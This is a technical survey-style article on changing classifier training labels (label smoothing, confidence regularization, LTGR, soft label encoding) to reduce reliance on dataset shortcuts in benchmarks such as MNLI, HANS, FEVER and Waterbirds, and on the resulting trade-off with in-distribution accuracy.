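# Changing training labels to reduce a model's reliance on dataset artefacts, and what it costs in in-distribution accuracy

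## Shortcuts, soft labels and the two accuracies

Label-side debiasing changes a classifier's training targets, but not its inputs or architecture, so that it relies less on shortcuts in its training data. A shortcut, or dataset artefact, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training dataset but is not part of the task. The usual approach is to make the label less certain for examples that a model could classify using a shortcut alone. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns language classifiers the size of BERT, a pretrained model with a little over a hundred million parameters that Google released in 2018. Researchers judge the methods by accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on test data where the shortcut fails. Much of the dispute is over whether raising the second must lower the first.

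### Two examples of a shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For the large datasets, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One premise in SNLI, the Stanford dataset, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while she talks to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that the woman is *not* taking money for any of her sticks. Many workers used negation because it is a quick way to contradict a sentence, so words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" predict the label "contradiction" even without the premise.

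Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure the effect of these habits. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later and more varied dataset, it reached 53.9% against 35.4%. Models that were also given the premise relied on the same clues. DIIN, a strong system of the time, scored 87.6% on the MNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 64.1% on the rest. These results don't mean the labels are wrong. The hypothesis about the woman really does contradict its premise, but negation and contradiction occur together too often in the dataset. A shortcut example is one like hers, whose label can be predicted from the shortcut alone.

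Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image counterpart called Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A model can therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone, but it would then mislabel a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird.

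The two shortcuts have different origins, in the terms of the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Birds and backgrounds are correlated in the real world, and Waterbirds exaggerates the correlation. The link between "not" and "contradiction" comes from how people collected the data. Training treats both alike because it rewards low error on the labels however the model achieves it. According to the survey, models tend to pick up a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

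### Hard labels, soft labels and the training loss

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a score $z_k$ for each class, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training compares these with a target distribution $q$. A hard label gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest; a soft label spreads the probability over several classes. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy

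$$\ell = -\sum_{k} q_k \log p_k = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k ,$$

where the second form follows because the $q_k$ sum to 1. Differentiating it with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k ,$$

the prediction minus the target. A training step pushes each logit against this difference, and the push vanishes only when prediction and target agree. Under a hard label that never happens, because a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite gap between the logits. Training goes on widening the gap for as long as it runs.

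Label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced, sets a finite goal. It mixes every hard label with the uniform distribution by the same fixed amount $\alpha$:

$$q_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\, q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K} .$$

With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, each wrong class receives 0.033 and the correct class 0.933. Suppose that for the bamboo-stick hypothesis a model already predicts 0.01 for entailment, 0.02 for neutral and 0.97 for contradiction. The hard label gives a gradient of (0.01, 0.02, −0.03), so the next step raises the contradiction logit further. The smoothed label gives (−0.023, −0.013, 0.037), so the next step lowers it. With the smoothed label, the gradient reaches zero when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln 28$, or about 3.3.

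For two classes the effect has a neat form. Let $t$ be the logit gap, positive when the model favours the correct class, and let $\varepsilon = \alpha/2$ be the probability on the wrong class. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rewrites the smoothed loss as

$$\ell_{\text{LS}}(t) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(t) + \varepsilon \log(2 + 2\cosh t) ,$$

ordinary cross-entropy at a reduced weight plus a penalty that grows as $t$ moves away from zero in either direction. The penalty falls on confidence as such, whether the model is right or wrong.

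Experiments in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) fit that reading. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.05$ cut the average mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.1% without smoothing to 72.7% with $\alpha = 0.1$.

Label smoothing softens the labels of all examples equally, whether or not a shortcut can solve them. To soften the labels of shortcut examples more, a method needs a shortcut degree for each example, a score from 0 to 1 for how far a shortcut can solve it. These scores usually come from a bias model, a weak model that relies on shortcuts, such as the hypothesis-only classifier above. An example has a high shortcut degree if the bias model gives its correct label a high probability.

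Soft labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a "teacher" network first trains on hard labels, and a "student" then trains on the teacher's output probabilities. Müller and colleagues write the student's loss as

$$(1-\beta)\,H(y, p) + \beta\,H\big(p^{t}(T),\, p(T)\big) ,$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy of a target and a prediction, $y$ the hard label, $p$ the student's output and $p^t$ the teacher's. The temperature $T$ flattens both outputs, and with $\beta = 1$ the student never sees the hard labels. Self-distillation is the case where student and teacher have the same architecture. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, use it as the basis of their debiasing method, confidence regularization.

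A teacher's soft labels, unlike smoothed ones, vary from example to example and show which wrong answers came close. Müller and colleagues showed that this detail helps the student. On handwritten digits, a teacher with 0.67% test error produced a student with 0.74%. A second teacher, trained with label smoothing, had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%. Smoothing had pulled the training examples of each class into a tight cluster, erasing most of the differences among them.

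### Three training datasets and their challenge sets

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data, which therefore contains the same shortcuts. Challenge-set accuracy is accuracy on data that researchers built so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Utama and colleagues tested their method with BERT on three pairs of training dataset and challenge set.

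Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Only five of these genres appear in the training data, so the development and test sets, with 20,000 pairs each, both have a "matched" half from those five genres and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

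*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced its partner, HANS, to test a suspicion that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. A model could learn this rule from MNLI, whose training set has 2,158 examples that fit it and 261 that break it. A second shortcut could account for 133 of those 261, which have a negation in the premise only. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete phrase or clause within it. For each of the three, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the rule holds and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from every template. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count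 as non-entailment. BERT got 0% of the pairs right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking dataset in which a model must decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Annotators produced its 185,445 claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, and here too negation was an easy alteration. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims are in refuted claims. A BERT model given only the claims reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for a constant guess.

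To remove this clue, they built FEVER-Symmetric. They started with 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second pair for each, with the same label but a contrary fact. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that supports it. In the second pair, both the claim and the evidence say he is American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs then gives two refuted pairs. The full set has 956 pairs. Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so its wording alone gives no information about the label. A later release has 708 development and 712 test pairs, according to *ProoFVer* (2021), which describes a fact-checking system evaluated on it.

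Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, labelled by whether they are paraphrases. Few of its non-paraphrases share most of their words, and only 20% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words are non-paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) supplied more non-paraphrases with high word overlap in *PAWS*. Their program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", and kept the results that a language model scored as natural. Five people then judged each pair, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. The part built from Quora questions has 11,988 training pairs and 677 for evaluation.

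| Training dataset | Training examples | Challenge set | Size | BERT, in-distribution | BERT, challenge set | Accuracies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,702 | HANS | 30,000 | 84.3% | 61.1% | Utama and colleagues |
| FEVER | 145,449 | FEVER-Symmetric | 956 | 86.2% | 58.3% | Schuster and colleagues |
| QQP | about 400,000 (all splits) | PAWS (Quora part) | 677 | 90.5% | 33.5% | Zhang and colleagues |

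The challenge-set figures need a baseline. Half of HANS is entailment, so a model that followed the word-overlap rule without exception would score 50%. Judging by the claim alone also gives 50% on FEVER-Symmetric. In the Quora part of PAWS 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, and a model that always said "paraphrase" would score about that. BERT stands 11, 8 and 2 points above these marks. (The FEVER figures leave out claims with too little evidence, because FEVER-Symmetric has none.)

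### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds needs no separate challenge set. Sagawa and colleagues divide the data into four groups by label and shortcut, which here is the background: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over these groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. When the researchers report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their share of the training data.

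An image network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. It had fitted every training image, including the 56 rare ones, but this did not carry over to new birds from the same group. MNLI examples can be grouped in a similar way, by their three labels and whether they contain a negation word. BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the worst group tends to be the neutral examples that contain a negation word.

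*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses Waterbirds, and reports results on both the dataset and a version with corrected labels. The results also show a weakness of worst-group accuracy as a measure. One rival method scored slightly higher on it with the original data, but its performance fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

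### Why the two accuracies may conflict

Ordinary test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In FEVER's development set, 90% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, a higher share than in the training set, so a model that stops using the phrase loses a helpful clue. When Schuster and colleagues reweighted the training examples to weaken the link between such phrases and the labels, BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the symmetric pairs but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER's own pairs.

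The loss may be avoidable. Utama and colleagues argue that a model which has really learned to reason better should keep its accuracy on the examples it already got right, with or without the shortcut. New data can achieve this. When Zhang and colleagues added their 11,988 training pairs to QQP, BERT went from 33.5% to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP. But such pairs are expensive to make, and getting a similar result from the biased training set alone is harder.

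Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy. Label-side debiasing softens the targets of shortcut examples. Example reweighting keeps each example's hard label but multiplies its loss by a weight. A related method, product of experts, trains the main model jointly with a fixed bias model, then uses the main model alone. Filtering and rebalancing change the dataset by removing shortcut examples or evening out how often the shortcut occurs with each label.

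## The case for softening labels on shortcut examples

The argument for softening the labels of shortcut examples is that hard labels make a model overconfident on them. The shortcut soon brings the model's confidence close to 100%, and after that the example has hardly any influence on training. A soft label limits that confidence, so the model can still learn from the example.

### Why hard labels might favour shortcuts

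With three classes and a hard label, the gradient on the correct logit has size 0.67 when the model gives each class equal probability, and 0.03 once the predicted probability of the correct class reaches 0.97. If a shortcut takes the model to 0.97 quickly, little gradient remains for learning the features that belong to the task.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and defines it formally. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. The proof covers a very wide network, two classes and two features that appear together in some examples. In one experiment, a small network used both coordinates of points in a plane to separate two classes. When a slight shift of the points made the horizontal coordinate enough to separate them, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different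 optimizer did not change this, but a penalty on the squared logits did.

The theory extends to tasks where the shortcut adds no information at all. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear model with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and an input

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,] .$$

The first entry is a shortcut $z$, which equals $y$ in 90% of the training examples, multiplied by $B = 10$. The second is the label $y$ itself, and $\delta$ is 298 entries of random noise. The model could reach zero error using the second entry alone. After training on 1,000 examples, its accuracy was 100% on those examples but less than 40% on test data where $z$ equals $y$ only 10% of the time.

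The margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, cross-entropy training moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is ten times larger than the perfect feature, a small weight on it gives a large margin. To fit the 10% of examples where the shortcut fails, the model then memorizes their noise.

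Puli and colleagues prove that the model gives the shortcut no weight if every margin must have the same finite value $b$. With no weight on the noise, the margin is $w_y + Bw_z$ where the shortcut agrees with the label and $w_y - Bw_z$ where it doesn't. Both can equal $b$ only if $w_z = 0$. They tested four losses that penalize margins beyond a certain point, on Waterbirds, on CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut) and on CivilComments (toxic online comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut). All four losses raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, by 5 to 10 points on Waterbirds and 7 to 10 on the others. These gains are averages over only two runs, and changing just the learning rate and weight decay moved the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points.

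Soft labels also set a finite margin. But the theory supports equal margins, and label-side debiasing gives shortcut examples smaller margins than the rest. Suppose the targets set a margin of 0.5 where the shortcut agrees with the label and 2.5 where it doesn't. Solving the two equations gives $w_y = 1.5$ and $Bw_z = -1$. Every prediction is correct, because the perfect feature outweighs the shortcut, but the model still uses the shortcut, with its sign reversed. Softening labels more on shortcut examples can therefore overcorrect, even when it fixes all the errors.

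The theory also assumes that some feature determines the label completely. This is nearly true for hair colour in a photograph, but many sentence pairs can be read in more than one way. The evidence linking overconfidence to shortcuts is also more circumstantial for language models. When BERT trains on MNLI, a quarter of the examples reach a loss below 0.1 (a probability of about 0.9 for the correct label) while the loss on most others is still high. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) suggests that shortcuts may explain these early drops.

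### Confidence regularization step by step

Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, uses three models. The teacher is a BERT model trained on the hard labels in the ordinary way. For each training example $i$ it gives a distribution $\hat p_i$ over the $K$ classes. The bias model sees only features that make up the shortcut. The probability it gives to the true label is the bias weight $\beta_i$, which serves as the example's shortcut degree. The student is a new BERT model. Its target $q_i$ comes from raising each of the teacher's probabilities to the power $1-\beta_i$ and dividing the results by their sum $Z_i$:

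$$q_{ij} = (\hat p_{ij})^{1-\beta_i} \,/\, Z_i , \qquad Z_i = \sum_k (\hat p_{ik})^{1-\beta_i} .$$

For an inference pair whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, the teacher might assign 0.90 to entailment (the true label), 0.07 to neutral and 0.03 to contradiction. If the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.8, the exponent is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Raising the teacher's three probabilities to that power gives 0.979, 0.588 and 0.496. Dividing each by their sum, 2.063, gives the student's target of 0.475, 0.285 and 0.240.

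| Bias weight | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.887 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.191 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
| 0.95 | 0.367 | 0.323 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The scaling multiplies the gap between any two classes' logits by $1-\beta_i$. This is the same as distillation with a temperature of $1/(1-\beta_i)$ on the teacher's output, chosen separately for each example. The temperature here is 5.

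Suppose the student already gives entailment a probability of 0.90. A hard label gives the entailment logit a gradient of −0.10, which raises it further, whereas the soft target gives a gradient of +0.425, which lowers it. Reducing the example's weight would make the hard label's increase smaller but never reverse it. If the student instead gives each class a probability of one third, the soft target gives a gradient of −0.142, so the student still learns that entailment is the most likely answer. Utama and colleagues contrast this with product of experts, which gives the model little or no incentive to solve shortcut examples and so effectively shrinks the training set.

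The scaling never changes the order of the classes, and the student trains on no hard labels, so where the teacher gives a wrong class the highest probability, the target does too. As the bias weight approaches 1, the target probabilities become nearly equal, and the student can learn little from the example.

The method has no setting to tune once the bias model is in place. That helps because most challenge sets come without separate examples for tuning. The choice of bias model still matters, however, and here the researchers used what they knew about each shortcut. For HANS, they trained a small classifier on measures of word overlap:

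- whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and what fraction of them do;
- whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise;
- how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning, according to their word vectors.

This bias model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on only about 12% of MNLI training examples, so heavy softening affected a small part of the data. The bias models for the other shortcuts took only the hypothesis or only the claim as input.

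### Its results on MNLI and FEVER

Utama and colleagues trained each model five times. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation where they report one. MNLI-hard contains the MNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Bias model | Test data | BERT | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI development, matched | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.3 ± 0.1 |
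| Word overlap | HANS | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI development, matched | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 0.2 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI-hard, matched | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Claim only | FEVER development | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 86.4 ± 0.2 |
| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 60.5 ± 0.4 |
| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

Accuracy on HANS rose by eight points, and in-distribution accuracy on MNLI did not change. Most of the gain came from two of the three parts of HANS. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% where it is a complete phrase or clause from the premise. It rose by less than a point, from 72.4% to 73.3%, on pairs that only share their words.

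Other methods did as well or better on some of the challenge sets. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS and 79.8% on MNLI-hard. Schuster and colleagues' reweighting method scored 61.7% and 66.5% on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, higher than confidence regularization did on both. Confidence regularization's advantage is in its in-distribution results. Product of experts lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set when trained against the overlap shortcut, and 2.5 points on FEVER's development set. Reweighting lost only 0.3 points on FEVER, so confidence regularization's advantage over it there is small.

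These results support the claim that a model can improve on a challenge set without losing accuracy on ordinary data, at least for these two training datasets, though the method did lose some accuracy on Quora Question Pairs. They are weaker evidence that the improvement comes from softening the right examples, since self-distillation without any scaling produced part of the gain on HANS. Utama and colleagues also found that the student's confidence matched its accuracy better than BERT's did.

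### Bias models without a known shortcut

The word-overlap bias model works only if someone has already found the overlap shortcut. In their second paper on the subject, Utama and colleagues replaced it with a BERT model trained on very little data. They expected this model to learn the shortcuts before it learned much about the task, and so to identify shortcut examples without anyone having to describe the shortcut.

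To check this, they added their own shortcut to MNLI. They put a number at the start of the hypothesis in 30% of the examples, using 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. In four versions of the dataset, the number matched the true label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these examples. BERT quickly learned to rely on the number. Early in training, it scored 100% on test examples where the number was right and close to 0% where it was wrong.

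An early snapshot of the main model is too unsure of its answers to serve as the bias model. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of around 0.4, barely above the one third of a random guess, so the bias weights would be nearly the same for all examples. Training for longer on fewer examples solved this. The researchers used 2,000 examples and three passes for MNLI, and 500 examples and four passes for Quora Question Pairs. They chose these numbers without using any challenge set. On the training examples that the bias model had not seen, they wanted its accuracy to be about 60% to 70% and more than 90% of its predictions to have a probability above 0.9.

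Confidence regularization worked nearly as well with this automatic bias model. Average accuracy over five runs was 67.7% on HANS, against 69.1% with the overlap features and 61.5% for ordinary BERT. On FEVER-Symmetric it was 66.1%, against 66.2% and 63.1%. In-distribution accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.9% on MNLI and rose from 85.6% to 87.9% on FEVER. On other inference datasets, MNLI models trained with the automatic bias model did better on average than those trained with the one built for HANS.

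A bias model trained on only 2,000 examples might vary with the sample, so the researchers trained ten on different samples of MNLI and compared their accuracy on examples that a simple shortcut classifier had got right ("easy") or wrong ("hard").

| Shortcut classifier | Accuracy on easy examples | Accuracy on hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

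The bias models favoured both kinds of shortcut in every run except one, which learned nothing and stayed at 33%. A failed run like that is easy to spot and redo. But the bias models also got about half of the hard examples right, so some examples that neither shortcut solves get high bias weights, and the student gets softer labels on those too.

The approach assumes that models learn shortcuts first, which isn't always true. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) confirms that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label grows. On Waterbirds, however, early in training, a network learned the true labels faster than it learned to label images by background alone. The paper attributes this to another shortcut, the class imbalance, since most of the birds are landbirds. A bias model trained briefly on such data could miss the background shortcut and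 learn the class imbalance instead.

An independent test of the automatic version gave more modest results. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) retrained BERT and the debiased model five times each and looked only at the HANS pairs that the overlap rule gets wrong, where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Part of HANS, non-entailment only | BERT | Confidence regularization |
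|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 53.2 ± 14.2 |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 6.5 ± 3.0 | 18.4 ± 5.9 |

The improvement on the overlap pairs is smaller than the spread of the BERT baseline. On the second kind of pair, the debiased model still gave the shortcut's answer more than 80% of the time, a failure that overall HANS accuracy can hide.

*Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020) extends the scaling beyond sentence-pair tasks to question answering, and handles several shortcuts at once. It lowers the teacher's confidence using a single function of several bias weights.

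### LTGR: finding shortcut words in the training data

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) kept the teacher, the student and the scaling formula but dropped the bias model. Their method, LTGR (Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer), instead calculates the shortcut degree from word statistics and the teacher's behaviour.

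The calculation starts with the local mutual information between each word $w$ and label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)} .$$

A word scores high only if it is frequent and unevenly spread over the labels. Suppose a word makes up 1% of the text and appears with the label "contradiction" 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Its score is $0.006 \times \ln 1.8$, or about 0.0035. A word a thousand times rarer that appears only with contradiction scores about 0.00001. The scores for each label have a long-tailed distribution, with a few high values and many low ones. Du and colleagues treat the top 5% of words as likely shortcuts, and these are mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation.

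The next step uses integrated gradients to find which words the teacher relies on. This technique moves the word vectors from all zeros to their real values in small steps (here 50). At each step it measures how strongly the probability of the true label responds to each word, then adds up the results into one importance score per word. An example gets a score $u_i$ of 1 if either of its two most important words is in the top 5%, and 0 otherwise. In one MNLI example, the premise is "equivalent to increasing national saving to 19" and the hypothesis is "national savings are 18 now". The model wrongly predicted entailment with a probability of 0.67, which Du and colleagues trace to the number 18.

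A second score, $v_i$, measures how early the model learned its final way of solving the example. It compares the model's importance scores after one pass over the data with those of the final model, after six passes. If both models predict the same label, $v_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two sets of scores, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. If the predictions differ, $v_i$ is 0. The shortcut degree $b_i$ is the sum of $u_i$ and $v_i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

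The student then trains on the ordinary distillation loss, with a weight of 0.8 on the scaled teacher output $s_i$ and 0.2 on the hard label $y_i$. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, this is the same as training on the single target $0.2\,y_i + 0.8\,s_i$. For the inference pair above, with a shortcut degree of 0.8, the target becomes 0.580 for entailment, 0.228 for neutral and 0.192 for contradiction. Even at a shortcut degree of 1, the target is 0.467 for the true label and 0.267 for each of the others. LTGR therefore avoids the case in confidence regularization where the target is uniform and no longer indicates the true label.

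Du and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the shortcut degree measures reliance on shortcuts. In 51.3% of the MNLI training examples, at least one of the model's two most important words was in the top 5%. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often at least one of two random words would be, since function words and punctuation make up much of any text. They also split the training set in half by shortcut degree and trained a model on the high-degree half first, then on the other. The validation loss fell quickly at first, then rose when training moved to the low-degree half. This shows that the halves differ in difficulty, but an example can be easy without containing a shortcut.

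### What LTGR achieved

The researchers compared LTGR with their own versions of other methods, averaging three runs of each. These are the results for BERT, in percent.

| Method | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 | 85.10 | 54.01 | 62.40 |
| Example reweighting | 83.54 | 76.83 | 57.30 | 84.32 | 56.37 | 64.89 |
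| Product of experts | 82.19 | 77.08 | 58.57 | 82.35 | 58.09 | 64.27 |
| LTGR | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 | 85.46 | 57.88 | 65.03 |

LTGR had the highest in-distribution accuracy on both datasets and was within about half a point of the best method on every challenge set. DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, showed the same pattern, with smaller gains on most challenge sets. Its accuracy rose from 53.83% to 55.88% on HANS and from 54.95% to 56.49% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric. Its in-distribution accuracy rose from 82.37% to 83.16% on MNLI and from 85.57% to 86.19% on FEVER.

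The HANS results need some caution because the untreated BERT model scored only 52%, nine points less than in Utama and colleagues' experiments. LTGR's 58% is still below their untreated baseline. Du and colleagues used a recurrent network as the classifier on top of BERT, and they suspect that this added complexity made the reliance on shortcuts worse. LTGR may therefore have had more shortcut reliance to correct than it would in a BERT model with a simpler classifier.

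In the most revealing test, they shuffled the shortcut degrees at random among the training examples. Accuracy on HANS was still 55.28%, so more than half of LTGR's gain there did not depend on softening the right examples. On MNLI-hard, however, accuracy fell to 73.66%, below ordinary training. Choosing the right examples therefore mattered for the hypothesis-only shortcut, but much less for the overlap shortcut that HANS tests. This makes sense because LTGR detects individual words, while overlap is a relation between two sentences.

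In a final experiment, Du and colleagues planted an easy shortcut by putting an unusual quotation mark before the hypothesis in 10% of the MNLI training examples labelled "entailment". They then added the mark to every hypothesis in the MNLI-hard test set. An ordinary DistilBERT model answered "entailment" every time. The LTGR model got 30.45% of the contradictions and 17.53% of the neutral pairs right, with in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged at 82.10%. Softer labels reduced the shortcut's influence, but it still determined most of the answers. Du and colleagues also found examples in the original data where shortcut words still had the highest importance scores for the LTGR model.

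## Soft label encoding: an extra class that absorbs the shortcut

Confidence regularization and LTGR take probability away from the correct label and share it among the wrong ones, whereas soft label encoding (SoftLE) gives it to an extra class that isn't a possible answer. He, Deng and colleagues proposed SoftLE in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023, published at the computational linguistics conference LREC-COLING in 2024) to find out whether changing the training labels can reduce spurious correlations. One of them, Mengnan Du, had led the work on LTGR. SoftLE keeps LTGR's teacher and student but replaces the word statistics with a much simpler measure, the teacher's confidence.

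### How SoftLE changes a label

The teacher is a BERT model that trains on hard labels for five epochs, or passes over the data. He and colleagues then pick out the training examples on which the teacher's confidence $c$ is above a threshold, 0.9 for MNLI. The shortcut degree of each of these examples is

$$s = \log_\alpha (c + \beta) .$$

The extra class, called the dummy class, receives $s$, and the true class receives $1-s$. All other examples keep their hard labels. In the paper's example, the premise is "Meet you at the bank" and the hypothesis is "See you by the riverside". The hard label (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4), with the dummy class last.

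He and colleagues give the two constants, $\alpha = 1.48$ and $\beta = 0.2$, in the 2023 version but not in the 2024 version. They chose these values to bring the true class down to about 0.6. With them, the label in the illustration corresponds to a confidence of 0.97.

| Teacher's confidence | True class | Dummy class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.91 | 0.734 | 0.266 |
| 0.95 | 0.644 | 0.356 |
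| 0.97 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 0.99 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 1.00 | 0.535 | 0.465 |

The true class's probability drops abruptly from 1 to about 0.76 at the threshold. Above the threshold it changes gradually and always stays above 0.5. SoftLE therefore can't produce the uninformative targets that confidence regularization gives examples with a bias weight near 1.

The student is a new BERT model with one more output than the teacher. It trains on hard labels, with 0 for the dummy class, for the first two epochs and then on soft labels. At prediction time, He and colleagues ignore the dummy class and take the highest of the remaining outputs.

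Suppose that at the switch the student gives the "riverside" example the probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.04, 0.01). Subtracting the target gives a gradient of (0.05, 0.30, 0.04, −0.39). The next step lowers the logit of the true class and raises that of the dummy class. It also lowers the logits of both wrong classes, as a hard label would, because their target is still 0. Once the dummy class is removed, the true class has all the remaining target probability, so SoftLE sets no limit on how far its logit can rise above those of the wrong classes. Puli and colleagues' argument for finite margins therefore doesn't apply to SoftLE, which in this respect is closer to example reweighting than to label smoothing.

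To see how much these labels can weaken a correlation, suppose 100 training hypotheses contain the word "not" and 80 of them are labelled "contradiction". The teacher is 0.97 confident on those 80 and unsure about the other 20. Softening moves 0.4 of each of the 80 labels to the dummy class, which leaves contradiction with a total of 48. The other 20 examples keep their full labels, so contradiction's share of the real classes falls from 80% to 48 out of 68, or 71%. The answer to He and colleagues' question is therefore a partial yes, because "not" still predicts contradiction. Cutting the share to half would take a shortcut degree of 0.75, but the formula's maximum is 0.465.

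### Extra classes before SoftLE

Researchers had long used an extra class to let a classifier decline to answer. In the simplest version, people label some training inputs "abstention" by hand, and the classifier learns this class like any other. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) describes this method, with references back to 2004. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) uses a graded version to defend against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. The training target for an altered input gives a "NULL" class a probability that rises with the size of the alteration. For example, this probability is 0.3 if 30% of the successful attacks in training needed a smaller alteration than the input received.

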